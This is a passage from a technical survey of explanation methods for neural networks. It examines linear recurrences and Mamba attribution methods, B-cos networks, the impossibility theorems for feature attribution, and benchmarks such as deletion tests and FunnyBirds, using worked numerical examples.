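yₜ = Chₜ + Dxₜ

The four matrices are the same at every step and for every input. The contribution of xₛ to a later output yₜ is CAᵗ⁻ˢBxₛ, so the coefficient on xₛ depends only on how many steps earlier it arrived. With A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0, the layer matches the earlier one-unit ReLU network as long as that network's unit stays on. For the input (4, −3, 2), the ReLU unit switched off, which removed the first two inputs' contributions. The linear layer keeps the same coefficients, so the three inputs contribute 1, −1.5 and 2.

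Such a layer can retain information over many steps without gates. If A is 0.99, a signal still has 37% of its strength after 100 steps. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues write in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* that deep state-space models perform very well on long sequences and train quickly because computers can process the steps in parallel.

Deep models place nonlinear layers between the linear recurrences. These layers usually process each step separately, so only the recurrences carry information across time. To reduce the whole network to one linear model, we still have to unwrap or freeze the nonlinear layers, but we don't have to freeze the recurrences.

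A fixed recurrence is limited because no input can change how the layer processes the other inputs. *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (Terzić, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks could tell if a sequence contained an even or odd number of ones. One layer of S4D, a state-space model with a fixed recurrence, scored 50.1%, no better than guessing.

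### Selection in Mamba

Mamba, the best-known recent state-space model, computes the parameters of the recurrence from the input. This is called selection. In simplified form,

hₜ = exp(τₜA)hₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

where u is the layer's input and τ and B depend on it, as does the matrix C that turns the state into an output. With A = −1 and B = 1, a token with τ = 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds a tenth of its own value. A token with τ = 2 keeps only 14% and adds twice its value. If the old state is 4 and the token's value is 1, the new state is 0.54 + 2 = 2.54. With the coefficients frozen, the token contributes 2 and gets no credit for deleting 3.46.

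Selection therefore brings back gates, but Mamba's gates depend on the layer's current input and not, as in an LSTM, on its previous state. So once we know a layer's inputs, we can write down all its matrices before running the recurrence, as in an ISAN. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state fades separately. This makes the model fast, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, and Terzić and colleagues show that this limits what one layer can track.

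SD-SSM also uses full matrices but, unlike the ISAN, doesn't need one for each symbol. It learns a dictionary of 5 to 20 matrices and mixes them for each input with softmax weights. At the size of the Text8 network, 20 matrices would take about 930,000 parameters regardless of vocabulary size, and the input can be continuous. After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, the best SD-SSMs were at least 99.9% accurate on all seven tracking tasks at lengths of up to 500. The best Mamba model scored 20.1% on modular arithmetic, one of the seven tasks. Replacing SD-SSM's linear output layer with a small ReLU network lowered its accuracy on that task from 99.9% to 71.9%.

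But exact contributions are useless in one of the same paper's examples. To show that selective models can track any system with finitely many states, Terzić and colleagues give each symbol a matrix and set the input term B to zero. To track whether the number of ones is odd or even, the state starts at (1, 0), the matrix for 1 swaps the two numbers, and the matrix for 0 leaves them unchanged. After three ones, the state is (0, 1), which means "odd". The answer is always right, but every symbol's contribution is zero, and the whole output comes from the starting state. A trained network doesn't have to use this solution, but the linear form allows it.

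### Reading contributions from Mamba

A Mamba block has nonlinear parts besides selection. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) names the SiLU activation (also called Swish) and a gate that multiplies the block's output as further obstacles to explaining the block.

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) unrolls the recurrence to get each token's contribution to each later one. A short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before SiLU acts on the sum, and applying SiLU to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. If two tokens supply 1 each, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. LaTIM normally leaves this error in place. For an exact version, Pitorro and Treviso removed the SiLU and trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 further without it. This reduced the decomposition error to zero, and the model scored 83.3 on German-to-English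 translation, compared with 83.6 for a model with SiLU and the same extra training.

The loss is small, but the sum can also be made exact without removing SiLU. Freezing SiLU's factor σ(2) = 0.88 would give each token 0.88 with no error. Even without SiLU, LaTIM freezes the selection parameters and the output gate. Its zero error, like Golden's tiny error, therefore confirms only completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the output.

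Pitorro and Treviso also tested whether LaTIM finds the right tokens. They trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task in which the correct source of each copied token is known. For Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for a method that treats the recurrence as a hidden form of attention.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, apply the same unrolling to VideoMamba, which classifies video clips. The split is exact for the state that the classifier reads in each block but only approximate for the class score, because later blocks transform the results of earlier ones. A version that used the classifier's own weights reproduced the score exactly, but it also credited tokens that only rescaled the signal, even though the final normalisation cancels rescaling. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore gave up this exactness and replaced those weights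 with an average gradient, kept only the strongest channels and reduced the scores of regions where different blocks disagreed.

READ was compared with MambaLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to Mamba and treats the selection parameters as constants. The scores combine insertion and deletion tests, and higher scores are better.

| Data set | Choosing frames, READ | Choosing frames, MambaLRP | Choosing regions, READ | Choosing regions, MambaLRP |
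|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.364 | 0.451 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.536 |
| COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.467 | 0.564 |

READ was better at finding the important frames on two of the three data sets and worse at finding regions on all three. Its main advantage is that it uses less memory. It needed 0.06 gigabytes beyond what the prediction itself used, while a fast version of MambaLRP needed 7 gigabytes.

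Among these papers, only the preprint *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) credits the selection parameters. It explains the difference between an image's class scores and those of a reference image, such as random noise. When two factors of a product both differ from their reference values, each gets the effect of its own change plus half of the interaction. This two-factor split is the same as Shapley values with the reference as the baseline. The term τₜBₜuₜ has three factors, which share their three-way interaction equally.

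Kakati and Puhan compared their method with MambaLRP on two sizes of VMamba, an image classifier, by replacing or blurring pixels in order of importance. Their method did significantly better on both models when they replaced pixels with the average colour. When they blurred the pixels instead, it was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent on the larger one, so crediting the gates had no clear benefit under that test. They also intervened on the model's mechanisms, such as selection and memory. The contributions their method calculated added up to the difference in scores to within rounding error, but did not predict the effects of these interventions.

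## What an exact linear explanation leaves undetermined

A single B-cos unit shows why contributions like Kakati and Puhan's can add up to the right total without predicting the effects of interventions.

### Many exact explanations of one output

Take the unit from the earlier two-layer example with B = 2 and the weights (1, 0), whose output for the input (3, 4) is 1.8. Any coefficients w₁ and w₂ for which 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 1.8 explain this output exactly. The table compares four reasonable ways to choose them:

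| Choice of coefficients | Coefficients | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the unit applies, W(x) | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.952 | −1.152 |
| f(x)x/‖x‖² | (0.216, 0.288) | 0.648 | 1.152 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.8, −0.15) | 2.4 | −0.6 |

All four pairs of contributions add up to 1.8. Depending on the choice, x₂ contributes nothing, lowers the output or supplies almost two thirds of it. An image allows far more choices, because 224 × 224 pixels with six numbers per pixel give each class 301,056 coefficients, and completeness imposes only one equation on them.

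The coefficients f(x)x/‖x‖² reproduce the output of any function at any input other than zero. They satisfy the definition of dynamic linearity that Groß and colleagues use, since they depend only on the input and the trained parameters. But they divide the output in proportion to the squared feature values, so at (3, 4) they assign 36% of it to x₁ and 64% to x₂ for every network. The explanation is complete, in that these contributions sum to the output, but it contains no other information about the network.

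Input times gradient adds up to the output here because doubling the unit's input doubles its output. The same is true of a whole network of B-cos units. It is not true of a network that starts with layer normalisation, where doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so input times gradient adds up to zero.

W(x) also depends on how a network computes its function. Two networks can both compute x₁x₂, one with x₁ as the gate and the other with x₂, and freezing the gates gives opposite explanations. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, has a similar weakness. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes two trees that compute the same function, but for part of the data TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each. Shapley values calculated from the function alone are the same for both trees. An engineer studying a network's internal workings may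 want explanations that reflect how it computes its function, but a rejected loan applicant probably doesn't.

### Contribution and sensitivity

In the B-cos unit, x₂ contributes zero, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.54 because this turns the input further away from the weights. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 3. The weight on x₂ is zero, so x₂ affects the output only through the cosine, which W(x) includes as a fixed number, like a frozen gate. A background pixel in a photograph can likewise affect a class score without appearing in the explanation.

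Increasing an input can also lower the output even when that input's contribution is positive. With weights (0.96, 0.28), the output at (3, 4) is 3.2, of which x₂ contributes about 0.90. Raising x₂ to 5 lowers the output to 3.14.

In a ReLU network, a coefficient of zero means that a small change to that input has no effect, because W(x) is the gradient inside a linear region. For example, ReLU(x₁) outputs 3 at (3, 4), and changing x₂ does not change the output. Many linear models match a ReLU network at one input, but only one matches it throughout the linear region around that input. A B-cos unit with several inputs and B above 1 is curved everywhere, so no fixed linear model matches it throughout any neighbourhood, however small.

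A ReLU network's linear model predicts exactly how the output changes with the input, but only within the current linear region, whose edge may be very close to the input. B-cos contributions don't show how the output would change, even for small changes to the input. Developers of B-cos networks could show the gradient next to the contributions, which would require one more backward pass.

### The case for the B-cos coefficients

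Böhle and colleagues defend W(x) by arguing that it contains the weights the network applies to the input, and that training aligns these weights with task-relevant patterns. Groß and colleagues also argue that alignment gives the contributions a meaning beyond their exact sum, and that the coefficients of ReLU networks generally lack this meaning. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue against the gradient, which they regard as a by-product of the computation because the network doesn't use it to make the prediction.

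This defence rules out f(x)x/‖x‖², since the unit never multiplies its input by those coefficients. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the effect of x₂ on the cosine, because the unit computes the cosine from both features and the designers chose to count the result as part of the coefficients.

Alignment is the better argument because if the input points in exactly the same direction as the weights, then W(x), the gradient and f(x)x/‖x‖² all equal ŵ, and the choice between them doesn't matter. For the unit with weights (1, 0), the gradient and f(x)x/‖x‖² give x₂ contributions of equal size and opposite sign. Their size is the output times the squared sine of the angle between input and weights. This is 64% of the output at the example's angle of 53°, but would be 3% at 10°.

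Trained networks don't seem to get close to this ideal. On the grid pointing game, the built-in explanations of convolutional B-cos networks scored far higher than integrated gradients did on the same networks, so the two must often disagree. The defence therefore supports using W(x) as a picture of the patterns the network detected in an input, but not using a pixel's contribution to predict what would happen if the pixel changed.

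### The impossibility theorems

People often want an explanation because they want to know how a change to the input would affect the prediction. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of explanation methods can't answer such questions reliably.

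The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness here is measured against a baseline, which can be the output for a single input or the average output over a whole data set. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The model itself doesn't have to be linear. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

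The main theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviours being compared inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this, as two very small ones with a single feature illustrate:

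A(x) = ReLU(x)

B(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8)

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features through models that depend on only one of them.

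By the theorem, someone who sees only the attribution can't do better than guess between two such behaviours. If the task is to tell rising models from falling ones, the probability of recognising a rising model plus the probability of recognising a falling one is at most 1 in the worst case, and a coin toss also achieves 1.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class without further knowledge about the model, but it doesn't prove that any particular SHAP explanation is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the failures aren't limited to contrived cases. For a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen parameter, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect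 on patients' survival. Given the theorem, the Shapley values alone aren't enough to support that conclusion.

How far the theorem reaches depends on the design:

| Explanation | Covered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP or integrated gradients for ReLU networks with biases | Yes | The methods have both properties and the networks are rich enough |
| Coefficients of a ReLU network | No | They are the gradient, which isn't complete |
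| Contributions in a ReLU network without biases | No | Doubling the input must double the output, so the networks aren't rich enough |
| Contributions in B-cos networks and coefficient generators | Not formally | They depend on how the network computes its function, while the theorem covers methods that depend only on the function |

The gradient is an exception. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Penalties that pull a generator's coefficients towards the gradient, as in SENNs, therefore bring them closer to an explanation with this guarantee. B-cos networks technically fall outside the theorem, but the units above still have both of the faults it describes: a zero contribution from a feature that matters, and a positive contribution from a feature whose increase lowers the output.

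Bilodeau and colleagues also tested these methods on five tables and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions to predict whether the output would rise and whether it was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient sometimes did much better on the tables, where the networks used ReLU, so the gradient is the unwrapped coefficient. On the images, it did no better than guessing, so an exact local coefficient can fail to predict the effect of even a modest change to one pixel.

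They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the network again. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of networks that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For the B-cos unit, a single extra run at (3, 5) shows that x₂ matters.

### Pointing games and known motifs

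If exactness doesn't determine which explanation is best, researchers need experiments to compare them. Much of the evidence for B-cos networks comes from tests that compare an explanation with the region or motif that people expect to matter. Groß and colleagues concede that such tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. They argue that their explanations are faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but in many B-cos networks the contributions from input times gradient would too. They leave direct tests of faithfulness to future work.

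The results on known motifs are still impressive. On the molecules with two halogen atoms, the B-cos network's explanations had a Jaccard score of 0.96, compared with 0.83 for integrated gradients on an ordinary network. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human taste, because the network classified every test molecule correctly, and doing so requires information from both the halogens and their positions.

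The same reasoning is less secure for the random graphs that contain either a "house" or a "cycle" motif. A network could detect only houses and predict "cycle" whenever it found none. An explanation that highlighted the cycle would then match the official answer but misdescribe the network. Groß and colleagues' explanations scored 0.84 on these graphs, but we can't tell from that score whether the network detected cycles or only the absence of houses.

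Pointing games have the same limitation, since they assume that evidence for a class comes from the photograph of that class.

### Deletion tests

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed pixels, so these tests are less direct than they look. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking changed considerably when the replacement changed, for example from black to noise or a local average.

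Even for an ordinary linear model, the feature that looks more important can depend on the test. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (10, 2), the contributions are 10 and 6. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by its contribution, so x₁ looks more important. Adding noise of 0.5 to a feature changes the output by 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, so x₂ looks more important. Neither result is wrong, because the first test ranks features by contribution and the second by coefficient.

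The insertion test gave more stable rankings. However, Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from steps in which the images were very unlike normal photographs. A method may therefore score well mostly because it quickly makes an image look normal again. They also found a trade-off, since replacements that removed more information produced stranger images. For most of the replacements they examined, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only the replacement.

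These problems affect several earlier comparisons, including the insertion scores for selected ReLU paths, the comprehensiveness scores for B-cos language models, and Kakati and Puhan's comparison with MambaLRP.

One remedy is to fine-tune the network on images with deletions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned each network on ImageNet with one randomly chosen patch deleted from half the images, so the position of the missing patch couldn't reveal the class. They then deleted each patch of a test image in turn and checked whether deleting the patches with the largest contributions lowered the class score the most.

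They report that a B-cos ResNet-50 and a BagNet, which scores small patches separately and adds the scores, had significantly more accurate explanations than standard networks. This is the best evidence that the B-cos advantage extends beyond localisation. However, fine-tuning helped the B-cos network less. With the most damaging patch deleted from every image, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 34.1% to 38.3% for the B-cos version. Deletions may therefore still have disrupted the B-cos network more.

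### FunnyBirds

With synthetic images, researchers can remove a whole object part and leave a natural-looking picture. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a data set of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images included birds with missing parts, so that removing a part during testing wouldn't produce a kind of image that was absent from training.

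To measure correctness, they removed one part at a time and compared each drop in the class score with that part's total contribution. Their score is the rank correlation between the two, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The last column averages correctness with two other measures: how well an explanation identifies the important parts, and how well it distinguishes between classes.

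| Network and explanation | Correctness | Equivalent rank correlation | Average of three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN, a ResNet-50 without biases | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| BagNet | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

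The B-cos network did better on correctness than every method applied to the ordinary ResNet-50. But its overall average is only 0.01 higher than that of integrated gradients, and retraining changed this average by up to 0.039 in the networks that Hesse and colleagues checked. They thank two of the B-cos researchers for feedback but had no obvious reason to favour B-cos, since their own design, X-DNN, scored lower.

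The low correlations matter more than the ranking. The B-cos network and X-DNN both give exact linear explanations, yet the contributions predicted the effects of removing parts rather poorly. Hesse and colleagues found that every method they examined was weak on correctness. They suggest that one importance score per region may be too simple to describe the real network.

The B-cos unit shows why an exact explanation can do badly on this test. Its contribution for x₂ is zero, but removing x₂ raises the output from 1.8 to 3. BagNet treats parts of the image more separately, so a part's contribution is closer to the effect of removing it. RISE had the highest correctness. It hides random parts of the image and records the effect, which is close to what the test measures.

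The B-cos network was also more sensitive to the background. Removing a background object lowered the class score by 5% or more in 13% of cases, compared with almost none for the ordinary ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising and didn't investigate the cause. Background objects may change the cosines, which would let them affect the score without large contributions of their own.

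### Human judgement and manipulation

Human ratings can't settle which exact explanation is faithful. The ratings in *B-cos LM* measured only understanding and agreement, and Hesse and colleagues point out that people can't directly judge whether an explanation is correct for a complex network. A more demanding study would show people the contributions, ask them to predict the output for a changed input, and check their predictions against the network's output. Someone who saw contributions of 1.8 and 0 would probably predict, wrongly, that changing x₂ has no effect.

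Explanations also need to withstand deliberate manipulation, for example by a lender who wants to hide the use of a protected characteristic. An unrestricted coefficient generator makes such manipulation easy. For two features, adding t × x₂ to the first coefficient and subtracting t × x₁ from the second leaves the output unchanged for any t. At (2, 4) in Hammer and colleagues' example, t = 1.5 turns the coefficients 1 and 3 into 7 and 0. An auditor who checked the predictions and the sum of the contributions would find nothing wrong.

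The coefficients of a ReLU network are harder to manipulate because the function determines them, so changing them also changes the network's output for nearby inputs. But an auditor who has only the outputs for a fixed set of test cases could miss the change. For example, networks A and B give the same outputs at 0 and 1, but their coefficients at x = 1 are 1 and −1.

B-cos units prevent the simple trick with t because each unit can only rescale a fixed list of weights. A whole B-cos network might still be open to manipulation, however. One could test this directly by training a network to keep its predictions while moving its contributions away from a chosen feature, then changing that feature to see whether the output still responds.
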